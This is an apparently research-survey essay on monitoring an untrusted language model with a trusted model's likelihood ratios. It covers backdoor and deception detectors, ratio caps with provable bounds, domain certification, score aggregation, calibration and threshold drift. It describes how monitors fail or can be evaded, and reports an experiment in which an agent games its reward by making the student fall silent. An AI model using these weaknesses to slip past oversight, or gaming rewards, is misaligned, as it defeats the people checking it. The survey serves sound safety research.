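No published experiment appears to measure how a second model's likelihoods differ between deceptive and honest answers. Related studies use the suspect model's own probabilities or activations.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) measured the average probability that a model gave to its own tokens in deceptive and non-deceptive responses. Some of the deception arose without instructions to lie, in scenarios that put the model under pressure. For Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, token probability was a weaker signal than asking the model how likely its answer was to be true, which gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 across the two models and two benchmarks.

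Even asking the model what it believed failed to detect false answers from some backdoored models. In one test, a Qwen model answered yes/no questions falsely when the prompt contained a woman's name. Its stated belief and its token probabilities both had AUROCs near chance for telling false answers from true ones, because the model was about as confident in its false answers as in its true ones.

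P_U may therefore be the same whether or not U is telling the truth, so any difference in the ratio has to come from P_T. A clean T that knew the answers to these questions would probably give false answers a low probability. The ratio would then be useful against this kind of backdoor, as it was against the backdoors CLEANGEN removed, but not for questions that T can't answer.

Cooney and colleagues tested an older detector that trains a classifier on the log-probabilities of the suspect model's answers to unrelated yes/no questions, posed after a statement. It worked well when models were prompted to lie. On thirteen models trained to lie, it performed at roughly chance, as did an earlier detector based on activations. A language model that read the suspect's private reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the rates at which it recognised lies and honest answers).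 The test favoured this method because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning explicitly included the hidden belief.

They also question whether many earlier test models were lying at all. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the reply as a reflex. A likelihood score doesn't depend on whether the model is lying, since it measures how expected the statement is, not what the model believes. A high ratio would therefore be poor evidence of an intention to deceive, though this may not matter to an operator who only wants to catch false statements.

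In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for untruthful answers by searching for unusual activity inside the model. They trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set (represented by "Alice") and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another (represented by "Bob"). The faulty rules stood in for untruthfulness, although the models had no aim to deceive. The detectors learned normal activations from easy "Alice" questions and then had to pick out the "Bob" cases among hard questions.

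On five arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.89 to 0.97. It was only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging a text's sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty rule for both. For Mistral 7B, the AUROC was much higher on populations, at 0.91, but no higher on sentiment. Using more names made detection harder on nearly every task, which suggests that detectors in an earlier version of the test had partly been recognising the name.

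These detectors respond to how a model reached its answer, which a likelihood score doesn't measure. A faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and T's likelihood for a correct "yes" is the same however U arrived at it. For Mistral, a detector that measured how far the activations were from normal had a mean AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method agreed, and 0.79 where they disagreed, so it detected how the model reached its answer even when the answer was true.

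### Finding what an answer leaves out

Omissions are even harder to detect with a likelihood score, because the missing statement has no tokens to score. Suppose U recommends a drug and leaves out a dangerous interaction. Every sentence it writes may be true and likely under T. The omission would mainly show up where T predicted the warning, perhaps as a low probability for the token that ends the answer, and averaging over the whole answer would hide it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues report that scoring individual calls failed on a customer-service benchmark where most failures were omissions.

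Another option is to generate text that favours whatever U avoids. *A new test for if your LLM is subtly manipulating you*, an exploratory experiment from December 2025 on the Rosmine ML Blog, did this by turning contrastive decoding around. The author trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 programming requests to answer with JAX, a Google software framework, and never with its rival PyTorch. On 50 new requests, the model did not use PyTorch once. The author then generated answers with an ordinary Mistral model, choosing text with a high value of

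log P_T − log P_U

where U is the manipulated Qwen and T is Mistral. This is the monitor's ratio with its sign reversed, so it favours words that an ordinary model would use and the manipulated one would not. The resulting answers used PyTorch 2.85 times as often as Mistral's normal answers did.

The experiment covers one planted omission, and the author describes it as a slow proof of concept. The post gives no result for the unmanipulated Qwen3-8B, an important control, so part of the increase could come from ordinary differences between Qwen and Mistral. To find the omission, someone would also have to ask about the right subject and then recognise that PyTorch was being withheld, rather than see it as another difference in style. The author suggests that a person worried about manipulation would probably do better to have a second model read every answer and comment on anything odd.

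## Can a limit on the ratio bound how often bad outputs occur?

Withholding outputs with a high ratio limits how often harmful ones reach the user, even though a high ratio doesn't show whether an output is harmful. If the system releases U's text only when P_U / P_T is at most some cap c, it produces any kind of bad output at most c times as often as T would. The operator doesn't have to recognise the bad output or describe it in advance. AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might work against their operators, and proposals in the field often pair a weak trusted model with a strong untrusted one.

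### Why the cap works

Suppose that U writes one text y in reply to a prompt x. The program releases it only if

P_U(y | x) ≤ c × P_T(y | x)

and otherwise returns nothing. Write R(y | x) for the chance that the user receives y. If y fails the check, R(y | x) is zero. If y passes, R(y | x) equals P_U(y | x), which is then at most c × P_T(y | x). Either way,

R(y | x) ≤ c × P_T(y | x)

Now let B be any set of texts, such as all replies that sabotage the user's files. Adding up the inequality over every text in B gives

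R(B | x) ≤ c × P_T(B | x)

If T would write a bad reply one time in a million, capping the ratio at 10 keeps the rate to at most one in 100,000, however U was trained. The proof requires P_U to be the probabilities the program actually sampled from. If the program always picks U's most probable token, for example, U writes its text with probability 1, and the check has to use 1 as P_U.

Users may not accept an empty reply, so the program may let U try again. Each try adds at most c × P_T(B | x) to the probability of a bad output, so with up to m tries the total is at most m × c × P_T(B | x). If the program instead keeps trying until a text passes, and a share ν of U's texts pass, the factor multiplying P_T(B | x) is c/ν. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) prove this bound in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. With a cap of 10 and one text in 1,000 passing, the factor is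 10,000, and the guarantee weakens from one in 100,000 to one in 100.

Vyas and colleagues also give a smoother rule. When the ratio P_U / P_T exceeds the cap c, the program releases the text with probability c × P_T / P_U. U writes the text with probability P_U, so the chance that U writes it and the program releases it is c × P_T. The bound for a single try is therefore the same, but the program withholds less. In the disk-space example, where the ratio was 600, a program with a cap of 10 would release "delete old backups" one time in 60 instead of never.

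### The cap applies to good answers too

The inequality holds for any set of texts, so it also limits how often the system gives correct answers. If T solves a problem one time in 1,000, a cap of 10 means the system can solve it at most one time in 100, however capable U is. The method is most useful when T is fairly good at the task and very unlikely to do harm. If T solves a problem 20 percent of the time and sabotages it one time in a million, a cap of 5 allows U to solve it every time while limiting sabotage to at most five times in a million.

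In practice, U may not be able to use that room, because honest models also differ in wording. The Llama models discussed earlier had perplexity gaps of up to 0.32 per token. A cap of 10 allows a total log ratio of 2.30, which a gap of 0.32 per token reaches in about seven tokens. Most longer answers would fail the check for harmless reasons.

### Keeping a model on its subject

One solution is to let the cap grow with the length of the text. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this in an algorithm called VALID, which keeps a chatbot to one subject, such as health advice, even when users write prompts designed to lead it elsewhere. A large general model takes the part of U. A small "guide", trained only on text about the subject, takes the part of T and scores each answer without seeing the prompt. VALID releases an answer of n tokens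 if

log₂ [P_U(y | x) / P_T(y)] ≤ k × n

where k sets how strict the check is. Otherwise U tries again, and after m failures VALID declines to answer. By the same proof as before, every prompt x satisfies

R(y | x) ≤ m × 2^(kn) × P_T(y)

P_T(y) doesn't depend on the prompt, so no prompt can raise this limit. A prompt that makes U more likely to write y also raises the ratio, and once the ratio is too high, y fails the check.

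An example from Emde and colleagues shows why the threshold depends on length. Suppose U gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to each token of an on-topic answer and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The ratio then grows by a factor of 2 per token for the on-topic answer and 10 for the off-topic one. The on-topic answer reaches a ratio of 128 after seven tokens, and the off-topic answer reaches only 100 after two, so no fixed cap separates them at every length. A limit of 4 per token (k = 2) separates them at any length. With one try, the bound on the probability of a ten-token off-topic answer is 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

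In the main test, U was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the guide, which had 184 million parameters, from scratch on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. They set k so that no answer in a collection of general-knowledge answers could have a probability above ε, whatever the prompt. At an ε of 10⁻⁵, VALID wrongly rejected 15 percent of medical answers. On the PubMedQA benchmark, the researchers counted a question as correct only if Llama chose the right option and the correct written answer passed the check. The score fell from 73.4 percent without VALID to 66.7 percent at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7 percent at 10⁻¹⁰.

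This guarantee, which Emde and colleagues call a domain certificate, limits the probability of each forbidden text separately. There are too many forbidden texts to list, so they don't add up the limits, and the total probability can be far higher than the limit on any one text. For example, an answer with 40 places where either of two words would do has about 10¹² versions. The system could give some version of that answer every time, even though each version had a probability of about 10⁻¹², well within a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues suggest that an ε of about 10⁻⁹ could keep off-subject answers to about one a year for a service handling ten requests a second, but that calculation is right only for one particular text.

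Limiting how often all off-subject answers occur would require the summed inequality, whose bound loosens as the threshold grows with answer length. The k that best separated medical answers from others was 5.35, which allows a factor of about 41 per token, or 10¹⁶¹ over 100 tokens.

Because the guide ignores the prompt, it gives the reply "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about tax returns, where the reply is sensible, or about showering, where it is not. A monitor could show T the prompt, but then any prompt that made T more likely to write something harmful would also raise the limit.

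### How much depends on the guide

VALID did much worse when Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, tested it against a wider range of off-subject text. On real chatbot conversations from a collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M, it rejected more than half of the valid medical answers at every setting where the bound was below 1. (A bound of 1 or more says nothing, since no probability exceeds 1.)

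Their own method, PRISM, starts with a pretrained Llama model of 1 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on text both on and off the subject. One version, PRISM-GA, lowers the guide's likelihood for off-subject text. Another, PRISM-BC, turns the guide into a classifier. The table gives their PubMedQA scores, which were 72.5 percent with no check, and the AUROC for recognising false medical claims:

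| Guide | Score at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Score at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ | AUROC, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID's guide | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0.801 |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% | 0.835 |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% | 0.924 |
| Llama without fine-tuning | – | – | 0.841 |

VALID's scores are far below those Emde and colleagues reported. This is probably because the forbidden text with the loosest limit determines the certificate, so adding more varied text to the collection can only weaken the certificate.

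PRISM-BC's guarantee is weaker than it seems, although the result shows almost no apparent downside. The proof for a single text works with any score in place of P_T(y), but a classifier's scores, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 1 over all texts, so summing them doesn't limit how often the system goes off topic. The result is better evidence that the classifier is good than that the guarantee is strong. PRISM also needs examples of forbidden text to train its guide, which VALID doesn't.

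The false claims are closer to what a monitor has to catch. The researchers reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had a Llama model write convincing explanations for the wrong ones. Llama without fine-tuning was a better guide on these than VALID's specialist, although it did worse than chance at recognising off-subject answers (0.286). General knowledge seems to help a guide notice falsehoods, which is encouraging for a monitor that uses an ordinary language model as T. But since a model wrote the false explanations, some of the difference may come from their style.

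### Long copies and short harms

VALID adapts an idea that Vyas and colleagues developed for copyright. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under a "safe" model that wasn't trained on the work. They get safe models by splitting the training data in two and training a model on each half. If a work appears only once in the data, one of the two models wasn't trained on it.

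A limit on the ratio was tested on an image generator after many copies of two pictures were added to its training data, making up about 2 percent of it. A threshold of 500 bits, meaning a ratio of 2⁵⁰⁰, rejected 3.5 percent of the generated images, and none of 2,000 images from the protected model copied either picture. Even a factor as large as 2⁵⁰⁰ gives a useful bound, because the estimated probability that a model would produce a particular picture it had never seen is about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, and multiplying the two gives less than 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

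Most harms that a monitor looks for are much more probable under T than accidental copying of a long passage. In an experiment with language models of 350 million parameters, the bound averaged 0.228 bits per token. If every token matched the average, a 100-token passage could be at most about 7 million times as probable as under the safe model. The safe model would give a typical passage of that length a probability of about 2⁻³²², so accidental copying would remain practically impossible. But if T produces a kind of harm one time in a million, multiplying that rate by 7 million gives a number above 1, so the bound doesn't limit how often the harm occurs.

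The guarantee also covers only one reply. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition guarantees nothing across many prompts. The same limitation applies to an agent that works in many steps. If harm builds up over 50 outputs, each with a ratio capped at 10, the combined cap is 10⁵⁰.

### Limiting each token or the whole text

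A program can also cap the ratio at a value c for every token while U is writing. It cuts off the part of each token's probability under U that exceeds c × P_T and shares it among the other tokens. T gave "backups" a probability of 0.004 and U gave it 0.8, so a cap of 2 limits it to 0.008. This is a strong defence against sabotage that takes a single word.

The per-token ratios multiply over a longer text, so a cap of 2 on each of 100 tokens allows the ratio for the whole text to reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If T gives a probability of 0.5 to each token of a harmful 100-token text, T would write that text about once in 10³⁰ attempts, but U could write it every time without exceeding the cap at any token. CLEANGEN's threshold of 20 worked well in tests, but it has the same weakness if one treats it as a guarantee.

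A fixed budget for the whole text solves this. The program multiplies the factors as U uses them, and once the product reaches, say, 10, T writes the rest. This gives the same bound as a cap of 10 on the finished text. U can depart from T at only a few points, so these should be where U's extra ability matters most.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, manage such a budget automatically, again to prevent copying. At each token, their program blends the distributions of a safe model and a riskier, more capable one. It gives the safe model just enough weight to stay within the current allowance, which for token number t is

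max(0, t × k − amount already spent − initial deduction)

Here k is the allowance per token, and any allowance not used on easy tokens carries over to later ones. The initial deduction is larger when some prompt tokens have a very high log-likelihood ratio, a sign that the riskier model has memorised the passage. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75 percent of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model, with almost no loss of fluency or factual accuracy. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a risky one of 70 billion, generation took only 1.1 times as long. A version that works on bytes instead of tokens lets the two models use different tokenizers.

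This suggests that a whole-text budget need not ruin the output, at least for copying, where the budget can be large. He and colleagues mainly limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio, though they also prove a version of their guarantee that limits the maximum ratio. Limiting the average is much weaker. Suppose the average may be at most 2.30, the logarithm of 10, and T commits some harm one time in a million. The system could then commit that harm in 20 percent of its replies and imitate T in the rest, whereas a cap of 10 on the ratio would limit the harm to one reply in 100,000.

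### Is it enough to stay close to a trusted predictor?

Developers already use the average log ratio in reinforcement learning, where they penalise a model for moving too far from the base model it started as. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that developers can't rely on this penalty to keep an advanced system safe. The base model only predicts what trustworthy people would do, so a system can stay close to those predictions and still do things those people wouldn't. Suppose people would never delete backups without asking, but the base model, uncertain in an unfamiliar situation, gives this a probability of one in 1,000. A cap of 10 on the ratio would let the system do it up to one time in 100.

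The formal argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives simpler ones more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts actions that pursue reward by any means. Both fit the data from before the event equally well, so that data can't rule the variant out. If describing the variant takes Δ extra bits, the predictor gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Once the event occurs, an agent can follow the variant from then on while diverging from the predictor by at most Δ bits in total. If Δ is 20, the predictor may give the behaviour a probability of only one in a million, but a limit of 20 bits still allows the agent to do it every time.

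Cohen and colleagues found a mild form of this in an experiment. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and was also the base model. They limited the agent's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per 256-token conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

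With a limit of 10 nats on its total divergence from the base model, an agent can always do something that the base model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations above the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time. Most of the divergence came at the start, because silence becomes likely under the base model once it is established. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the agent was silent at least as often, although the divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

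The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour, silence, that its predictor failed to rule out. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor and silence isn't catastrophic.

This objection doesn't invalidate the ratio-cap inequality, which limits U relative to T, whatever T is. It means that P_T(B) may be higher than the operator thinks. The operator could estimate P_T(B) by sampling from T. If 30,000 samples contain no sabotage, T's rate is probably below one in 10,000, in which case a cap of 10 keeps the system's rate below one in 1,000. But someone has to be able to recognise sabotage in the samples, and the estimate holds only for situations like those sampled, whereas the objection is about new ones. A tighter budget would also help, but would reduce usefulness as described above. Changing the measure of distance may make the problem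 worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even with a perfect model of the trusted people.

### Using the lowest plausible probability

Their preferred answer is a more cautious predictor. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it. If one hypothesis gives two actions 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each, the predictor uses 0.5 and 0.3, and asks a person for help the remaining 20 percent of the time. As long as the true description of the people is in the set, the predictor never gives an action more probability than they would. Any cap relative to the predictor therefore also applies relative to the people. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced this predictor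 and shows that events that would be extremely unlikely with the people in charge stay unlikely when the predictor acts in their place, and that it asks for help less and less. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) apply a similar idea to existing models in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their method suits an operator who has several models and expects some number s of them to be safe, without knowing which. The program picks a model at random, draws a text from it and computes the text's probability under every model. It releases the text with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R failed tries, it returns nothing. With only U and T, and s equal to 1, each draw of "delete old backups" would have a 0.3 percent chance of release.

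Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a bad output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With four models and s equal to 3, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of them. The method is designed to withhold answers that only one model could have found, because the operator can't tell whether that model is brilliant or malicious. Kalai and colleagues regard low overlap as a crucial limitation, because even harmless language models may assign so little probability to one another's texts that the method rarely releases anything.

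## What would it take to run this as a monitor?

A cap on the ratio withholds harmless answers along with harmful ones. A monitor can instead release most of U's output and report a score for each text. The operator must decide how to combine the token scores, how high a score must be to raise an alarm, and how to respond to an alarm.

### From token scores to one score

The simplest way to score a text is to take the mean of its token scores, but this hides short suspicious passages. Suppose harmless tokens have a log-likelihood ratio of 0.1, and U writes 1,000 tokens, including five in a row with a ratio of 5. Those five tokens raise the mean only from 0.100 to 0.125, and two harmless answers could easily differ by more than that.

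The highest single token score would catch the passage, but it would also raise frequent false alarms, because most long harmless texts contain an isolated oddity. A sliding window is a compromise. With r_i for the score of token i and w for the length of the window, it averages every run of w tokens and keeps the highest average:

score = max_i (1/w) × (r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_(i+w−1))

| Summary | Nothing odd | One odd token | Five suspicious tokens in a row |
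|---|---|---|---|
| mean of 1,000 tokens | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| highest token | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| highest ten-token average | 0.1 | 0.59 | 2.55 |

Only the window clearly separates the last two columns. It would do little to catch one-word sabotage, such as "backups", because that looks just like one odd token.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists this summary among several for activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues used such probes to find requests for help with cyberattacks. In one test they hid the requests in very long prompts full of code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

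| Summary of the token scores | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| highest single tokens | 0% | 44.0% |
| highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probes differed in more than how they summarized their scores, and those scores were not likelihoods. But taking the mean failed for the same reason as in the example, and the single-token version raised far too many false alarms.

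Longer windows suit changes that affect a whole text. *User-side Model Consistency Monitoring for Open Source Large Language Models Inference Services* (Miao and Fang, 2025) studies how to detect providers that secretly run a smaller or compressed model. It scores each text by the window that agrees least with the model the provider promised, and windows of 100 tokens separated the models better than windows of one or ten. A worse model leaves small deviations throughout its text, so more tokens give more evidence. A monitor's operator doesn't know how long a harmful passage will be and could run several window lengths at once, though each adds false alarms.

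### Calibrating on harmless output

Each kind of output needs its own threshold, set using harmless examples of that kind. Suppose the highest ten-token average exceeds 1 in one percent of harmless emails and exceeds 3 in one percent of harmless mathematical proofs. A shared threshold of 3 would miss the five-token passage above if it appeared in an email, while a shared threshold of 1 would flag far too many proofs.

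A thousand harmless texts per task are enough to set a rough threshold for a 1 percent false positive rate, since about ten of them will score above the threshold. A rate of one in 100,000 would require at least several hundred thousand texts. The operator can't be sure that U's calibration texts are harmless, but if only one output in 100,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing none. If U often produces bad output on a task, however, the calibration will treat some of that output as normal. Having someone read the highest-scoring calibration texts would reduce this risk.

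A model's settings also matter. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to detect providers that answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Honest providers use different temperatures, add hidden instructions or penalise repeated words, and each of these shifts the scores. The researchers therefore ran the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, found a threshold for each and used the highest. The false positive rate was at most 6.9 percent on any of the 26 honest services they tested. When they left the repeated-word penalties out of the calibration, it rose to 26.9 percent on the model developer's own service.

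Using the highest threshold makes the test less sensitive. An operator who controls U knows its settings and can calibrate for each one separately.

### Different tokenizers and missing probabilities

If the tokenizers differ, the operator can compare the models over stretches of text where both models' tokens start and end at the same characters. For example, if T splits "backups" in two and gives "back" a probability of 0.02 and "ups" a probability of 0.2 after "back", its probability for the word is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004. This is slightly too low if T could also build the word from other tokens. With different tokenizers, windows should cover a fixed number of characters instead of tokens.

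Without U's probabilities there is no ratio, but the operator can still correct T's surprise for the amount that T expected, much as Fast-DetectGPT does. For each text, Mei and colleagues compute

z = Σᵢ (sᵢ − Hᵢ) / √(Σᵢ σᵢ²)

Here sᵢ is the scoring model's surprise at token i, Hᵢ is its expected surprise if it had generated the token itself, and σᵢ² is the variance of that surprise. For text that the scoring model wrote, z should roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so it exceeds 3 about once in 740 texts. The researchers adjust the temperature in the formula until the scores centre on zero, then count the texts above 3. This adjustment removes shifts that affect every text.

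Correcting for expected surprise greatly improved detection. Each audit covered 200 requests, with a tenth of the answers coming from another model. Across four tests, the corrected method detected the main substitute model in 33, 69, 89 and 100 percent of audits, while counting texts with unusually low likelihood detected it in at most 13 percent. Calculating the expected surprise requires the scoring model's probabilities for its full vocabulary. When only the 20 most likely tokens were used, the 69 percent detection rate fell to 8 percent.

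In a monitor, even the harmless text would come from U rather than T, so z would not centre on zero for that text and would need to be calibrated for each task. Also, z can't distinguish a phrase that U was almost certain to write, such as one prompted by a backdoor trigger, from an unlikely word that U happened to pick at random.

### Why the score should rank cases

Suppose that one output in 100,000 is bad, and that the monitor catches 90 percent of bad outputs with a false positive rate of 1 percent. Among 10 million outputs, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags about 100,000 good outputs, which is about 1,100 false alarms for each bad output it catches.

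To bring this down to one false alarm for each true one, the false positive rate would have to be about nine in a million. Catching every bad output instead of 90 percent would still leave 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Security teams have the same difficulty with computer intrusions, where an analyst may have to investigate every alert by hand, according to *HIDBench* (2026). That benchmark tests language models as intrusion detectors. On one pair of its datasets, the average share of alerts that were correct fell from 78 percent on the easier set to 7 percent on the harder one.

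The score is still useful for choosing which outputs to give a second check that takes more compute. In the example, about one in 1,100 flagged outputs is bad, compared with one in 100,000 among all outputs. Suppose the second check, such as a larger model that reads the whole exchange, also catches 90 percent of the bad outputs it reads and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It has to read only about 1 percent of all outputs, and it leaves 81 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. People could review that many, with about 12 false alarms for each true one.

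This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag unusual but harmless texts, more false alarms will remain. A reader that judges content is therefore a better second check than another likelihood score.

Kramár and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed on about 8 percent of prompts, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the difference was within a wide margin of uncertainty.

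An operator who can review only a fixed number of outputs, say 500 a day, could take the highest-scoring ones instead of using a threshold. Ranking outputs within each task is best, because a single list across tasks might consist of the untrusted model's cleverest proofs.

### Perplexity as an alarm in system logs

*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues, July 2026) used a language model's perplexity to look for hackers in computer logs. The detector, built on a small Qwen model, was trained on harmless log entries, with a summary of recent entries as context. High perplexity marked an entry as suspicious. Across ten recordings of simulated attacks, the average AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.684 for an earlier method.

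Smoothing the scores over neighbouring entries accounted for part of this, raising the average from 0.889. Smoothing helped because attack entries came in long runs. A monitor could also smooth scores over an agent's successive actions, but this would dilute the score of a single act of sabotage.

On one recording the detector ranked entries backwards, with an AUROC of 0.254. More than half of that recording's entries were harmless but of kinds that hardly appeared in the training logs, and many of these contained random-looking strings. The researchers reversed the score for this recording and reported 0.746. An operator wouldn't know to make this reversal, and without it the average over the ten recordings falls to 0.88.

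The study gives no false positive rate at a working threshold. A rate of 1 percent would have produced about 30,000 false alarms among the 3 million harmless entries. Attacks made up 5.7 percent of the data, a far higher share than anyone would expect for sabotage. Otsu and colleagues recommend using the score to prioritise entries for human review, and recalibrating it when software or workloads change.

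### What pooling evidence buys

Averaging scores over many texts can reveal a change in a model that is too small to detect in any one text. Suppose that harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that a change to U raises their average by 0.1. The average of n independent texts has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so about 1,300 texts are enough to detect the change 90 percent of the time with a 1 percent false positive rate. But if the change instead makes one output in 100,000 score 10 points higher than usual, the average rises by only 0.0001, and the same test would need about 1.3 billion texts.

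In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compared whole distributions of scores to detect changes in the model behind a commercial service. They had five OpenAI models write invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured each text's perplexity under GPT-2. They then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two collections in the share of texts below any given perplexity. The test distinguished all four pairs of successive models and raised no false alarms when both collections came from the same model.

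With 22,000 texts per collection, the test detected a change of four percentage points in the mixture of two models, but not a change of one point. Simpler statistics, such as word count and tone, also separated the models well and took less computation.

Detecting a change takes far less text if the service returns probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" repeatedly and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. In tests on small models, averaging these probabilities removed enough noise to detect a single step of fine-tuning. They also checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed any of them. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23 percent of the services they could reach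 on a large marketplace returned probabilities. The method would suit an operator who rents U and needs to know when to recalibrate.

The number of requests matters most when the two models are similar. Mei and colleagues mixed short answers from Qwen3.8-27B with some from its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, and measured how often an audit noticed:

| Share of answers from the older model | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
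|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |

A model from another family, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was much easier to detect. At a 10 percent share, audits of 100 requests detected it 97 percent of the time. But when the older Qwen model ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, audits detected it at most 7 percent of the time, regardless of their size.

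These tests check whether a model is the promised one, so a model that had a backdoor from the start would pass. A dishonest provider might also recognise the test prompts and use the promised model only for those, which is why *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. More generally, a detector that does well on cases that weren't adapted to it may still fail against a model or an attacker that adapts to it.

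### Rounding errors

Computers round the numbers inside a neural network, and the result depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests in progress. Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, showed how much this can change a text. They tested a fast form of speculative decoding that should reproduce a model's greedy output exactly. On 1,190 prompts it did so for these shares:

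| Number format | Identical outputs |
|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits, about two or three significant digits) | 45% |
| FP16 (16 bits, about three or four digits) | 87% |
| FP32 (32 bits, about seven digits) | 100% |

When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding error can change which one ranks higher, and every later token is then based on different text. In BF16, 11 percent of English poems matched, compared with 88 percent of grammar corrections, where there is less choice of wording. The changes were often harmless, such as "cause" instead of "create", and scores on standard tests did not fall consistently. Rounding might also explain the unexpected results for speculative decoding in the CLEANGEN experiments.

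A monitor should score the text that U actually delivered, using probabilities recorded as U wrote it, because running U again may produce a different text. Even for the same text, the probabilities differ slightly depending on whether U generates it token by token or scores it in one pass. Miao and Fang found that this had a larger effect than changing the graphics processor. Both effects were small compared with that of using a smaller model, so they should rarely hide a ratio as large as 200 or create a false one. They matter more for tests that look for slight changes.

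*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the randomness by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed. More than 98 percent of tokens then match the checker's predictions. A few mismatches are normal, so the method adds up the size of the disagreements over many tokens. It identified a model compressed to 4 bits with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. An operator could use it to confirm that the U and T in service are the ones used in calibration.

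### When U improves and T stays the same

Thresholds age in monitoring as they do in text detection, because each new version of U can shift the resting level even if T never changes. The GPT-2 measurements by Dima and colleagues show how far. These are the average perplexities of text from five OpenAI models, from the least to the most advanced:

| Writer | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 24.1 |
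| text-babbage-001 | 10.0 |
| text-curie-001 | 6.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 7.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 5.8 |

If an operator had set an alarm at a perplexity of 24 for the first model and kept it for the last, a text would have needed four times the last model's usual perplexity to trigger it. The stronger models' reviews and news stories were mostly easier for GPT-2 to predict, so an old threshold would miss suspicious ones. On difficult technical work, the usual perplexity could rise instead because T can't follow the reasoning, and an old threshold would cause false alarms.

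Recalibrating the threshold after each update to U restores the false positive rate but not the detection rate. Suppose an update raises the score that one percent of harmless emails exceed from 1 to 3, because U now writes more text that T rates as unlikely. The five-token passage, which scores 2.55, would have raised an alarm before the update but no longer does. A stronger T would narrow the gap between the two models, but operators can replace T only as fast as they find stronger models they can trust.

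### Long reasoning and tool use

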